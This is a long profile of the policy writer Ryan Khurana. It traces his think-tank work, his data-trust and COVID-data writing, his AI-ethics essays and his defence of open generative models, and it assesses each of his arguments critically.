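# Ryan Khurana: career and writing on AI policy

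## Education and early work at free-market think tanks, 2014 to spring 2018

Ryan Khurana is a Canadian writer on technology policy who has also worked in data science and in product roles at AI companies. Khurana now works at TwelveLabs, a video AI company, and is a non-resident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank in Washington. Khurana has published essays in the governance magazine Palladium since January 2019, most recently in December 2025. Most of the biographies documenting this career came from Khurana or an employer, and they sometimes contradict each other.

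A think tank researches public policy and argues for particular policies. Its fellows publish under its name, and a non-resident fellow has a main job elsewhere. Much of what Khurana wrote for think tanks is about when the law should intervene. A prior restriction, such as a rule against AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, limits a technology before anyone has misused it. Liability after the fact holds a person or company responsible once harm has occurred, without restricting the technology. A prior restriction may block useful products along with dangerous ones, while liability comes too late to protect the first people harmed.

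Generative AI and open models both matter to Khurana's later career. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video. An open model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and modify. Khurana calls such models "open-source".

### Degrees and first posts

Khurana studied philosophy, politics and economics at the University of Manchester from 2014 to 2017, according to a career list on the expert-advice site Office Hours. A biography at the Consumer Choice Center says he earned a First, the top class of British degree. He took a Master of Management Analytics at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management in 2019 and 2020. The Canadian think tank Cardus also lists both degrees. When he wrote his early articles, he knew some economics but was not yet a data scientist.

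Khurana began policy work in London at the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), which describes itself as an educational charity and free-market think tank. Khurana lists two internships there, one in August and September 2016 and another from February to May 2017. The second involved research on how the NHS pays family doctors, and some writing on AI and the labour market.

By December 2017 Khurana had co-founded JADA Consulting. A contributor biography at the opinion site Comment Central describes JADA as an attempt to tackle social problems through innovation and private enterprise, while the Consumer Choice Center calls it a business development consultancy for "disruptive tech companies". Khurana left JADA off the later Office Hours list.

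Khurana was a senior fellow from October 2017 to July 2019 at IREF Europe, the Institute for Research in Economic and Fiscal Issues, which favours economic freedom and tax competition between European countries. There Khurana researched why owners of European startups so often sell to another company instead of listing shares on a stock exchange, and how policy could encourage listings.

Khurana was also a research fellow at the Consumer Choice Center, which campaigns against rules that limit what consumers can buy. Its page lists three articles from 2017. Two, from 29 September, opposed the removal of Uber's licence in London and Ireland's Public Health Alcohol Bill. The third, from 19 November, was about regulatory capture in European policymaking, in which interest groups gain control of the rules meant to bind them.

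Khurana then spent a few months at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that argues for free markets and against most new regulation. Khurana lists the job as "policy analyst", from January to May 2018, and the Consumer Choice Center gives the same title. CEI lists Khurana as a "research associate" during the spring of 2018, which is probably more reliable because it comes from the employer. Khurana's work there consisted of three blog posts, a co-written paper on European data law and a bibliography on the platform economy, the part of business that runs through online marketplaces and networks.

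### AI and jobs

Khurana's early writing on automation was more pessimistic than what followed. In the second of two posts published by the IEA in February 2017, *Artificial Intelligence, automation and the labour market (Part 2)*, Khurana accepted that new technology creates more jobs than it destroys but worried about what kind of jobs they would be. Khurana argued that factory machines had helped the least skilled, because almost anyone could operate them, while computers had done the opposite. Manual workers who lost well-paid jobs crowded into retail and other services, which held down wages there, and people starting out found it harder to work their way up.

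Khurana argued that AI also threatened managers, since it could take over mental tasks as readily as manual ones. Three kinds of jobs seemed safer to Khurana: those that need empathy or critical thinking, which machines lacked; those so specialised (professional wine tasting, advice on fast-food franchises) that automating them would not repay the cost; and those in places where the public or the workforce resists automation. Khurana did not think any of these protections was permanent, and expected everyone to gain in the long run, but thought that in the short run displaced professionals might push down the wages of less qualified workers and drive some people out of work altogether. Khurana proposed education reform, looser rules on hiring and on starting a business, and a single payment to replace complicated benefits, either a basic income or a negative income tax, under which people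 below a certain income receive money from the tax authority instead of paying it.

A year later the worry had mostly gone. In *Will AI take your job?*, a cover story for the IEA's magazine, Khurana (2018) set out to answer Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the Oxford Martin School. Khurana overstated their 2013 study by reporting that it predicted 47% of US jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. They were assessing what machines might become able to do, not forecasting how many people would lose their jobs.

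Khurana's reply still has some force against the more careful claim. A job is a bundle of tasks that produce something of value only in combination. A lawyer has to find clients, understand what they need, research the law, reach a conclusion and explain it. A machine that does the research better than any human does not replace the lawyer, who can spend the time saved on something more valuable. Khurana still expected a skills gap. Because schools and training lag behind demand, pay would rise for the few people with the right skills and fall for everyone else. Khurana proposed more flexible contracts and a freer education market, and now wrote that redistribution should not be the focus. This was a shift from about a year earlier, when Khurana had proposed a basic income, though partly to simplify the benefits system.

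Khurana made the case to American readers in a post for CEI, *If Trump Is Serious about Jobs, Embrace AI and Loosen Labor Laws*. The Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market publisher, reprinted it on 21 April 2018 as *How AI and Looser Labor Laws Will Create Jobs*. The post starts from an old paradox in economics, that when people learn to use a resource more efficiently, they often end up using more of it. Khurana applied this to labour, arguing that if technology makes each worker more productive, a firm will want more workers because each brings in more revenue.

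Khurana's example was the cash machine, which took over the cash counting and balance updates that had filled a bank teller's day. But it also made branches smaller and cheaper, so banks opened more of them and needed more tellers, who now spent their time on customers. Khurana concluded that technology has "always" affected work in this way.

The post doesn't mention that cheaper branches lead to more tellers only if the extra branches attract enough extra business. When customers don't want much more of a product, higher productivity means fewer workers are needed to make it. Growth in demand in one industry doesn't show what will happen in others, and in Khurana's own 2017 account of displaced manual workers, the adjustment went badly.

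Khurana blamed regulation for most of the real risk. His main example was nursing. In the post, he cited a prediction of 1.2 million unfilled vacancies for registered nurses within four years, and suggested that long certification puts off people who might otherwise retrain. He also disputed a claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, that radiologists would become obsolete because software could detect tumours more accurately. Khurana answered that radiologists also judge whether an operation is worth the risk, explain findings and owe a duty to the patient. He argued that they would work with AI and spend more time on the rest of the job.

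The more serious objection at the time was more about who would be worse off than about the number of jobs. Joseph Stiglitz, the Nobel laureate whom Khurana cited as an example of the panic, had warned that AI would make inequality worse. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Work*, an evidence review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, supported Khurana on the number of jobs, finding that growth in services had typically made up for jobs lost in manufacturing. But it also found that low-educated manufacturing workers had lost income. The researchers could not tell from the literature whether stable totals concealed losses for particular groups, or whether the new service jobs were as secure as the old ones.

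By the following spring Khurana had moved some way towards this concern and was recommending a form of redistribution, a subject Khurana had told policymakers a year earlier not to dwell on. In an article for the Washington Examiner on 12 April 2019, *If Democrats don't get optimistic about automation, they'll lose 2020*, Khurana cited Brookings Institution research showing that Republicans had won 46 of the 50 congressional districts most at risk from automation. Khurana praised Andrew Yang, then running for the Democratic nomination, for taking the subject seriously, but wrote that Yang's universal basic income may be "politically taboo". Khurana preferred the "data dividend" proposed by Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, which would pay people for the data they generate. Khurana gave the example of truck drivers, who had not been paid even though recordings of human driving had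 helped to train the software that might replace them.

In his 2018 articles, Khurana wrote that AI could do only narrow, well-defined tasks, that this would hold for the foreseeable future, and that communication was beyond it. This premise has proved false, since general-purpose models now hold conversations and carry out long sequences of varied work. That weakens his argument based on jobs being bundles of tasks, because a system that can do most of the tasks in a job competes with workers differently than a cash machine does.

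The dispute continues. In 2026, Stiglitz signed a letter warning that AI could displace workers on a large scale, though it could also greatly raise living standards. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, two economists who usually favor markets, signed it too. The Foundation for Economic Education's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026) responds to that letter. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) also still considers most fears of AI job loss misplaced, though it quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that partly attributes a wave of white-collar layoffs to AI.

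### Data, privacy and startups

Khurana's other subject in spring 2018 was the regulation of companies that collect data. A House of Lords committee had just published a report on how Britain could lead in AI, and Khurana replied in CEI's *AI in the UK*, which the IEA also ran on 18 April. The committee wanted the government to review whether big technology companies were monopolising data. Khurana thought the word "monopolising" was absurd because the committee had itself named seven companies with separate data sets, and because a company can copy and share data without using it up.

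Network effects make a service more valuable as more people use it, and many critics infer that the largest firm will stay on top. Khurana pointed out that Google had overtaken search engines with more users and more data. He argued that it stayed ahead through learning by doing, constantly adjusting its algorithms to make better use of the data it had. This is a fair point about unused data, but it is less reassuring for startups, since a company with many users has far more chances to learn by doing than a company with few.

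Khurana then criticized the committee's proposals on explainability and bias. Khurana argued that deep neural networks were responsible for much of the recent progress in AI but that their decisions were hard to explain to a layperson, so requiring explanations would delay the newest methods. Closer oversight of data sets for bias would burden small firms most, because their smaller data sets were more likely to be biased. Khurana called such rules "ex ante regulation", meaning restrictions imposed in advance, and argued that they would protect the incumbents the Lords wanted to rein in.

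Khurana responded to Mark Zuckerberg's April 2018 appearances before Congress in *Don't Forget How Amazing Social Media Is*, which the Foundation for Economic Education reprinted on 13 April. Khurana complained that neither party had acknowledged Facebook's benefits: nearly free contact with distant friends and relatives, customers abroad for businesses in poor countries, and a way for people to report that they were safe after a disaster. Khurana argued that connecting with others necessarily means giving up some privacy, and that Congress should keep to "permissionless innovation", letting companies launch products without asking first, and leave the market to judge how Facebook fixed its problems.

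This works well enough for things people choose to post. But the scandal behind the hearings was that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had allegedly misappropriated Facebook users' data, and people can hardly punish a company in the market for a use of their data they don't know about.

Khurana's longest work of the period is *European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and Lessons for U.S. Privacy Policy* (Radia and Khurana, 2018), a paper opposing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. He wrote it with Ryan Radia, CEI's regulatory counsel, and they published it on 23 May, two days before the law took effect. Some American senators were showing interest in similar rules, and Radia and Khurana urged them not to copy Europe's.

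Radia and Khurana first object to the law's cost, citing an estimate that Fortune 500 companies had spent an average of $16 million each on preparing for it, and mid-sized firms $550,000. Fines could reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater. From this they predicted that small firms would struggle and markets would become more concentrated. The figures don't fully support that prediction because they include no estimate for startups. Better evidence comes from the consultancy London Economics, which found that strict consent rules in Britain had led firms to analyze data in-house instead of hiring specialists, which benefited larger companies. Radia and Khurana also correctly predicted that Europeans would face a flood of consent pop-ups.

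They also argued that the law's new rights conflict with each other. People may demand a copy of their data in a portable format, but any method of exporting data also gives thieves a way to steal it. People may demand erasure, but a blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, works because nobody can alter past entries. The authors also thought that requiring firms to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose would prevent unplanned discoveries.

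Radia and Khurana were more tentative about AI. No single provision of the GDPR created a right to an explanation of an automated decision, though some legal scholars had inferred one and the Lords had recommended it. They expected that if such a right were established, companies would choose models that were easier to interpret but less accurate, and investment in more advanced techniques would fall.

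The GDPR paper is in some tension with the post on the Lords. In April, Khurana had argued that a large data set gives no lasting advantage because the advantage comes from skill in using data. The GDPR paper, published in May, objected that consent rules would harm startups by keeping them from the data they need to improve their products and grow. Both claims can be true if a startup needs some data but gains little from having a great deal. Khurana did not say how much is enough, which a regulator would need to know to decide whether Google's data shuts out its rivals.

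## The Institute for Advancing Prosperity and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2018 to early 2021

In May 2018, the month he left the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Khurana founded the Institute for Advancing Prosperity, a Canadian non-profit on technology policy. He directed it until April 2020. According to the Foundation for Economic Education, the institute focused on the social and economic effects of disruptive technologies. According to Khurana's biography in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021*, it also aimed to advance Canadian debate on technology policy and improve the country's reputation for innovation.

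On Office Hours, Khurana says the institute published research reports and op-eds on data governance, automation, AI strategy, algorithmic failure and the management of new technologies. The reports are hard to trace, as is any website, staff list or funding statement. It isn't clear whether anyone besides Khurana worked there.

The Institute for Advancing Prosperity was probably small, because Khurana, its director, had several other commitments. His IREF fellowship and Rotman degree both overlapped with his work there. From September 2019 to May 2020 he was also a data scientist at Teranet, where he managed a team of four that built a method for forecasting house prices in ten Canadian cities.

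Khurana was still speaking for the institute in February 2020, when he discussed the GDPR and entrepreneurship in the United States and Canada on a podcast from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank (*Tech Policy, Entrepreneurship and more with Ryan Khurana*, 2020). The January 2021 biography lists his directorship as a past position. It is unknown whether the institute formally closed.

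Khurana also says that publications including Scientific American, the Toronto Star and the Financial Post have featured his writing. He gives no titles or dates, and the articles are as hard to trace as the institute's reports, so what he argued in them is unknown.

### Data trusts and Sidewalk Toronto

Khurana says his work at the institute included advising Waterfront Toronto, the public agency redeveloping the city's lakeshore, on how to design a data trust for Sidewalk Toronto.

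This was a plan to build a neighbourhood full of sensors and digital services. All three levels of government announced it with Sidewalk Labs, Google's sister company, in October 2017, according to The Logic's *Cracks in the Sidewalk*. The legal scholar Botero Arcila (2025) writes in *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* that it was the largest smart-city project yet planned in North America or Europe.

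A data trust manages data on behalf of the people or public the data concerns, and has set duties in doing so. Whoever collects the data gives the trust control over it. A company that wants to use the data, for example to study how pedestrians move through a crossing, applies to the trust. The trust checks the request against its own purpose, then approves it, attaches conditions or refuses. This is appealing for a city street, where nobody can ask every passer-by for consent.

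A data trust need not be a legal trust. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Examining the role of data trusts in smart cities* explains that looser models drop some of the stricter rules, such as requiring all beneficiaries to agree before the trust changes its purpose. This gives managers more flexibility, but it also means that data collected to time traffic lights could later be used for a purpose residents never accepted.

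Sidewalk Labs set out its version on 24 June 2019 in a three-volume, 1,500-page plan. According to the Centre for Free Expression's *"Urban Data" & "Civic Data Trusts" in the Smart City* (2019), a "civic data trust" would govern the "urban data" generated within the project area.

The main objection was that the company had designed the arrangement before involving the people whose data it would govern. Alison Paprica, a health policy researcher at the University of Toronto, makes this point in National Magazine's *Designing data trusts*. Paprica and colleagues count public engagement among the essential traits of a successful data trust; a trust can comply with the law and still fail if the public doesn't accept it.

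The Toronto Region Board of Trade counted itself among the strongest supporters of Sidewalk Labs, but it thought a private company lacked both the capacity and the mandate to set up the governing body. It recommended the Toronto Public Library instead, because the library had expertise and people trusted it.

The Centre for Free Expression's *Google's "Urban Data" Plan* (2019) went further and called "urban data" an invented category that would help Google's companies evade regulation. That charge is harder to prove because it is about motive, but the category does raise a real problem. Privacy law generally depends on whether information identifies a person, and a category defined by where the information came from could make that harder to determine.

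The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser to Sidewalk Labs in October 2018 because she was concerned that some sensors might pass on personal data without first removing whatever identified people. The company replied that it would remove this information itself but couldn't control third parties, according to The Logic's *Smart cities non-profit launching data trust tech platform to promote Canadian firms*. A data trust could in principle require every company to remove it, but only if the trust had the power to turn companies away.

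Khurana's part in this is uncertain. The Logic's *MaRS Solutions Lab developing data trust primer for Waterfront Toronto* reports that Waterfront Toronto commissioned a primer on data trusts and split the cost with Sidewalk Labs. That shows Waterfront Toronto sought outside help, which makes Khurana's account plausible but doesn't confirm it. What he advised is not publicly known.

The same is true of his statement that he presented "new data ownership models" to federal parliamentarians and that an MP championed them. He does not name the MP or the models.

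People who own their data can sell it or demand payment for its use, which fits the data dividend that Khurana supported in April 2019, whereas a trust makes such decisions for a whole group. *Data Trusts*, a white paper from the Canadian AI company Element AI, discusses both ideas, along with a "bottom-up" approach from the academics Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, in which people choose a trust and pool their data in it. Neither ownership nor a trust that people choose to join works well for street sensors, because a recording of a busy pavement has no single owner and the pedestrians in it haven't signed up to anything.

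Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, so the civic data trust never had any data to govern. Botero Arcila calls the project the most notable failure of its kind to date.

### Technology against COVID-19

Khurana wrote again about public uses of data in *How East Asian Countries Are Using Technology to Contain COVID-19*, which the Foundation for American Innovation published on 7 April 2020. He compared how China, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan had used data against the virus and asked what the United States could adopt from them.

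He considered China's approach mostly reactive. The government had acted late, so it imposed severe lockdowns and used data to enforce and then relax them. In Hangzhou, people uploaded their temperature every day to an app developed by Alibaba, which gave them a green, yellow or red code. Anyone who dropped from green to yellow or red had to quarantine. Officials used phone locations and purchases of fever medicine to look for violations.

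South Korea relied on testing and public disclosure. After a disastrous outbreak of MERS, an earlier coronavirus, it had given health officials the power to demand data from hospitals, companies and the police without a warrant. The officials traced where infected people had been and published much of what they found, which startups turned into risk maps. South Korea also has one of the world's strictest privacy laws, and Khurana thought people probably cooperated with the surveillance because that law had earned their trust.

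He gave no evidence for that, and the article contains a reason to doubt it. Despite privacy law, the public alerts revealed so much about suspected cases that some people suffered stigma and harassment.

Singapore's TraceTogether app used Bluetooth to record which users had been near each other and kept the data for 21 days. Khurana wrote that it had attracted less criticism than the Korean alerts because only public health officials could re-identify people. But in January 2021 the government acknowledged that police could use the data in criminal investigations.

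Khurana was most impressed by Taiwan. It combined immigration and customs records with clinical symptoms to identify high-risk travellers. It also searched health insurance data for patients with flu-like symptoms who had tested negative for flu, and tested them for COVID-19. Volunteer programmers built tools such as a tracker for face masks. Khurana thought Taiwan had contained the virus better than its neighbours and that its values were the closest to those of Western countries.

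He recommended that the United States combine approaches from several countries. The government should put aside its quarrels with the large technology companies and work with them, as China had with Alibaba. It should communicate as openly as Singapore and release more data for programmers to use, as Taiwan had. For the next pandemic, it should consider South Korean-style surveillance with privacy guarantees.

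The comparison can't show how much of the success came from data, because Taiwan and Singapore also restricted travel early, and Singapore had built isolation hospitals after SARS. Khurana acknowledged that Singapore was already turning to broader social distancing because its contact tracing had gaps, and that no Asian model would transfer in full to a country as large and varied as the United States.

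His view of privacy law had changed since 2018, when he and Radia treated the GDPR mainly as a cost to business and an obstacle to discovery. This article suggests that a strict privacy law may make people more willing to share data. It also gives the state a much larger role than his earlier writing did, though an epidemic is a stronger case for intervention than a social network.

### The Montreal AI Ethics Institute

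Khurana was a research fellow at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit for research and education on AI ethics, from July 2020 to February 2021. In October 2020 he also joined the property company CBRE as an analytics program manager and stayed until he moved to WOMBO in June 2021.

Abhishek Gupta founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and led its research. He was also a machine learning engineer at Microsoft and, according to The Conversation, sat on a responsible AI board there. The institute announced that he had died on 30 September 2024.

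The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised research for a general audience, ran public workshops and advised governments. In January 2021 it sent the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence a set of recommendations, *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), which drew on a workshop from the previous September. The recommendations included rewards for people who report failures in AI systems and a compulsory budget line for responsible AI.

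Khurana says he studied the industrialisation of AI there, including its effects on workers and how managers can best handle it. He also says he ran sessions with stakeholders and developed teaching material on the ethical use of AI in organisations. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* lists him as a researcher on a team of 15 under Gupta, and the January 2021 edition lists him as writer-in-residence. Khurana signed an op-ed in the October edition, and an introduction and a research summary in the January edition.

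#### Virtue instead of principles

The op-ed, *Virtues Not Principles*, tries to explain why so much work on AI ethics had changed so little. In the foreword to the same report, Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, counts more than 180 sets of AI ethics principles. Khurana argues that the field had concentrated on good outcomes when it should have been concerned with good behaviour. People write checklists in response to harms they already know about, so a checklist can't cover new ones.

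Khurana thought principles fail in two ways. Often nobody adopts them, because they are either too weak to make a difference or too much trouble to follow. In other cases the powerful adopt them and empty them of meaning, which he called "recuperation". For example, a company may set up a review board that can't overrule anyone, or turn compliance into a barrier against new competitors.

His remedy was to cultivate the four cardinal virtues of ancient Greek philosophy in everyone who builds or manages AI. Prudence helps an engineer judge whether a problem needs AI or only a simpler program. Fortitude lets someone report a problem when doing so could damage their career. Temperance keeps ambition and curiosity from clouding judgement, and justice means treating others fairly, including people unlike the system's builders.

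To develop these virtues, Khurana suggested that companies have staff work through moral problems together and set aside time for reflection. He also wanted people to argue against their own side, as he said teams in the Apollo programme had done. He wrote that when they disagreed about how to land on the Moon, each team had to write a paper defending an option it opposed.

The warning about compliance as a barrier to entry resembles the arguments in his 2018 articles, but the rest differs considerably. In 2018 Khurana had wanted the market to judge how Facebook fixed its problems, which relies on companies responding to incentives. Now he wrote that "Good incentives are no substitute for good citizens."

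He is right that a rule depends on the people who apply it. But he also complained that ethical work driven by values is hard to audit, and virtue is even harder to audit. A regulator can check whether a company tested its software for bias, but it can hardly check whether the managers have become more temperate.

The October report also summarises a paper by the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who agreed that principles weren't enough but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Mittelstadt suggested making AI development a licensed profession and focusing more on the ethics of organisations than of individuals, so that companies as well as their staff would be held responsible for misuse.

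Events soon gave some support to Mittelstadt's side. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job there after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. The January 2021 report opens with an essay by Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio condemning Google's treatment of Gebru. She had fortitude, but courage does little for the public if an employer can remove anyone who shows it. That is a reason to want legal protection for dissenters as well as better character.

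#### Work and "scarce genius"

Khurana's introduction to the labour chapter of the January 2021 report is closer to his stated subject. He argued that the pandemic had sped up the adoption of AI just as millions of people needed to return to work. He drew attention to research on gig workers, who carry risks that employers used to bear. In India, digital platforms had brought in workers whom the caste system had kept out, but had also subjected them to new surveillance. Khurana's focus had changed since his 2018 discussion of the cash machine. He was now asking about the quality of the work and who bore its risks, as he had in his first articles on automation.

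He also summarised *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*, a paper by the economists Seth Benzell and Erik Brynjolfsson. It addresses why the shares of national income going to workers and to owners of capital had both fallen, when a fall in one should mean a rise in the other. Benzell and Brynjolfsson proposed that the missing income goes to a third factor called "genius", which includes exceptional talent, the organisation that can use it on a large scale, and assets such as intellectual property or a dominant platform.

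If genius is the bottleneck, the usual advice to teach new skills to people on low and middle wages may lower their pay, because more of them would compete for work that earns a shrinking share of income. Increasing the supply of genius would make it cheaper and raise the productivity of everyone who works alongside it, leaving more income for other workers. The policies that follow include more high-skilled immigration, wider access to top universities and looser intellectual property law.

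Khurana said that this holds only if the model is correct. Still, it undercuts his 2018 proposal for a freer education market, which he expected to help close the skills gap. It also complicates his earlier defence of Google's lead as a matter of skill, because in the genius model few firms have that kind of skill and others can't easily copy it.

Khurana added a political argument, that top earners gain from keeping genius scarce. He argued that Ivy League universities stay selective to limit how many people hold their degrees, not because they lack room. He wrote that politicians find it easier to promise training for the middle class because creating more elites would threaten the existing elite.

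## Generative AI companies, open models and Canadian AI policy, 2021 to 2025

In June 2021 Khurana left CBRE for WOMBO, a Toronto startup that makes entertainment apps with generative AI, and stayed until May 2023. From then on Khurana wrote about AI while working for companies that sold or used it.

### WOMBO, Maple Leaf Sports and Entertainment, and Cardus

WOMBO released its first app in March 2021, three months before Khurana joined. The app animated a user's selfie so that the face seemed to sing and dance to a chosen song, according to Toronto Life's *Ben-Zion Benkhin is making your selfies dance and sing*. A second app, Dream, followed in October 2021 and made pictures from text. Users typed a phrase such as "gorillas on a rollercoaster" and picked one of 32 art styles, according to Apple's *AI-Powered Illustration Made Easy*. People downloaded the two apps more than 100 million times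 that year, and Google named Dream its best US app of 2022, according to a report on WOMBO's 2024 funding round by the technology news site BetaKit.

Office Hours gives Khurana's title at WOMBO as "Machine Learning Lead" for the whole period in its career list, but as "Chief of Staff" in its introduction. Khurana also appeared as chief of staff in an October 2022 article and, some months later, on The Peak's podcast *Why artificial intelligence is suddenly everywhere*. One person could easily have done both jobs at such a small company, and nothing on record distinguishes the two roles. Khurana "helped launch WOMBO", according to a later speaker biography at Realscreen, a television industry conference. By Khurana's own dates, that can only refer to Dream and what came after it.

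WOMBO shut the lip-sync app in 2023 because of copyright problems. In 2024 a proposed class action accused the company of collecting face scans from users in Illinois without consent, but the case was dismissed that September.

Khurana's next known job was at Maple Leaf Sports and Entertainment (MLSE), which owns the Toronto Maple Leafs and the Toronto Raptors. The start date is unclear. The earliest dated record of the job is *Maple Leaf Sports & Entertainment debuts generative AI video editor*, a post that Khurana co-wrote and that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published in September 2024. It gives Khurana's title as lead for machine learning and advanced analytics. An event page from BrainStation (2025), a training company, lists Khurana in the same role in July 2025.

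The post describes a system for finding and assembling highlights from the teams' archives, which MLSE began developing in June 2024. Staff upload low-resolution copies of the footage. A model from TwelveLabs, Khurana's later employer, turns each stretch of video into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Clips with similar content get similar numbers, so an editor can type "player getting emotional after a win" and the software looks for the closest matches. An editor can also upload a whole script. Anthropic's Claude model then plans searches, retrieves the clips and puts them in order, and the editor asks for changes in ordinary language. The system then produces a file that opens in professional editing software, which fetches the full-resolution originals.

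The system doesn't create footage, though the phrase "generative AI video editor" might suggest that it does. In a talk listed as SVG's *Maple Leaf Sports & Entertainment Changes the Game with Twelve Labs* (2025), Khurana presented a case in which the system cut 16 hours of searching to nine minutes. That figure comes from the customer and covers only search and retrieval. The Realscreen biography calls the system an "industry-first", which is harder to check.

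The project is a good test of Khurana's 2018 argument that jobs are bundles of tasks. The editors lost one task and kept the rest, roughly as the argument implies. But before the new system, a separate media team had pulled clips for them, and searching was a much larger part of that team's work. The post has no information on what the team's members do now.

Khurana was also a NextGEN Fellow at Cardus. The fellowship is undated, but the Cardus biography mentions work in startups and Fortune 500 companies, so the biography was probably written after Khurana had moved from CBRE to WOMBO. It describes Khurana's aim as innovation that raises prosperity and respects the "values and virtues society ought to care about", which is close to the position of *Virtues Not Principles*.

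### Eshoo's letter and the reply

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes images from text, on 22 August 2022. A month later Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to the national security adviser and the White House science office, urging them to deal with this and similar "unsafe releases".

Her letter, which the voter-information organisation Vote Smart reproduces, is more specific than the word "panic" suggests. She wrote that people had used the model to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women and pornography, some of it showing real people. Eshoo thought some were probably also making sexual images of children. OpenAI's rival model, DALL-E 2, blocked much of this. Stable Diffusion also had a filter, but anyone with the code could bypass it. She also quoted Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, who had told users that if they wanted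 to make offensive images, they should do it on their own hardware once the model was released.

Eshoo concluded that Stability "knew or should have known" how people would misuse the model and had taken no visible steps to prevent it. She asked officials to look into export controls, which already cover some technical data with both peaceful and dangerous uses. She still commended Stability's aim of democratising AI and was promoting a national research cloud for the same purpose.

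Khurana replied on 10 October in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). The byline disclosed Khurana's job at WOMBO, whose best-known product turned text into pictures. Khurana therefore had a commercial interest in whether open image models were restricted, but the article does not discuss how a restriction might have affected the company.

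Khurana's argument begins with the claim that every general-purpose tool has harmful uses, and that American policy had for decades declined to restrict the tools themselves. People create and share vile material online, yet few want gatekeepers for the whole internet. The First Amendment also protects much offensive and pornographic speech.

Khurana argued that if someone uses a tool to break the law, the law should punish that person afterwards, unless the maker built the tool for that purpose. Stability had not built its model to produce grotesque images, any more than Adobe had built Photoshop to do so. Khurana also argued that a restriction would sacrifice the technology's benefits. Stability sold cheap access to a filtered version, and in under two months other companies had built many new products on it. Programmers working from the released code had rebuilt many of DALL-E 2's features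 for much less money. Khurana expected the same technology to help detect illegal images and authenticate genuine ones.

Khurana again prefers liability after the fact to prior restriction, but this case is harder. The comparison to the internet is the weakest part of the argument, because a host can take down a web page, but nobody can recall a model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. Photoshop is a better comparison, but a convincing fake used to take skill and time, while Stable Diffusion needs only a sentence. That will increase the number of fakes, though it doesn't change who is to blame for a particular image.

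Khurana and Eshoo disagreed mainly about when a toolmaker is responsible for harm. Khurana would hold it responsible only if it intended the harm. Eshoo's standard was closer to negligence, under which a company also does wrong if it can foresee the harm and does nothing. Khurana did not explain why intent is the right test, and the article leaves out Mostaque's message, which is the best evidence against Stability on either standard. Khurana later proposed a safe harbour for model makers, which at least attaches conditions to their protection. Punishing users also requires finding them, and Eshoo had pointed out that nobody could know how much illegal material people were making on their own machines.

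Her fear about children proved correct. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images of child abuse from a single dark-web forum. American law, though, has so far mostly matched Khurana's preferred remedy. A federal law of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and required platforms to remove them on request. It imposes duties on users and platforms but doesn't restrict the models themselves. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

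### Did computing power stop mattering?

Khurana made one testable prediction in the article. He wrote that the era of "whoever owns the most compute wins at AI" was ending, because developers could now build good models cheaply and distribute them widely.

He had some grounds for this in 2022. CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Stable Diffusion was small enough to run at home on fairly cheap hardware. But the experience of his own employer, WOMBO, was evidence against it. In March 2022 a funding round had collapsed just as WOMBO's app was going viral, leaving the company with what BetaKit calls a "million-dollar server bill" and, according to its founder, no money.

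Khurana was right about the cost of using AI, which has probably fallen by more than he expected. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different dates, and found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Their figures cover only the price of running a model, not the price of building one.

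Open models have stayed close to the leaders too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a public closed model first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman and Bye's work, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both measures exclude unreleased closed models, so the true gap may be wider.

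A lag of three or four months is short enough for users to ignore for most purposes, but it still exists, and Amazon does not lack computing power. Open release lets other people use a model that a rich company has built, but it doesn't mean they could have built it themselves.

The best evidence for Khurana's stronger claim comes from Anthropic, and it shows that the size of a training run doesn't determine who leads. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. McCandlish added that much of the recent growth in what models can do had come from better algorithms, not only from more computing power.

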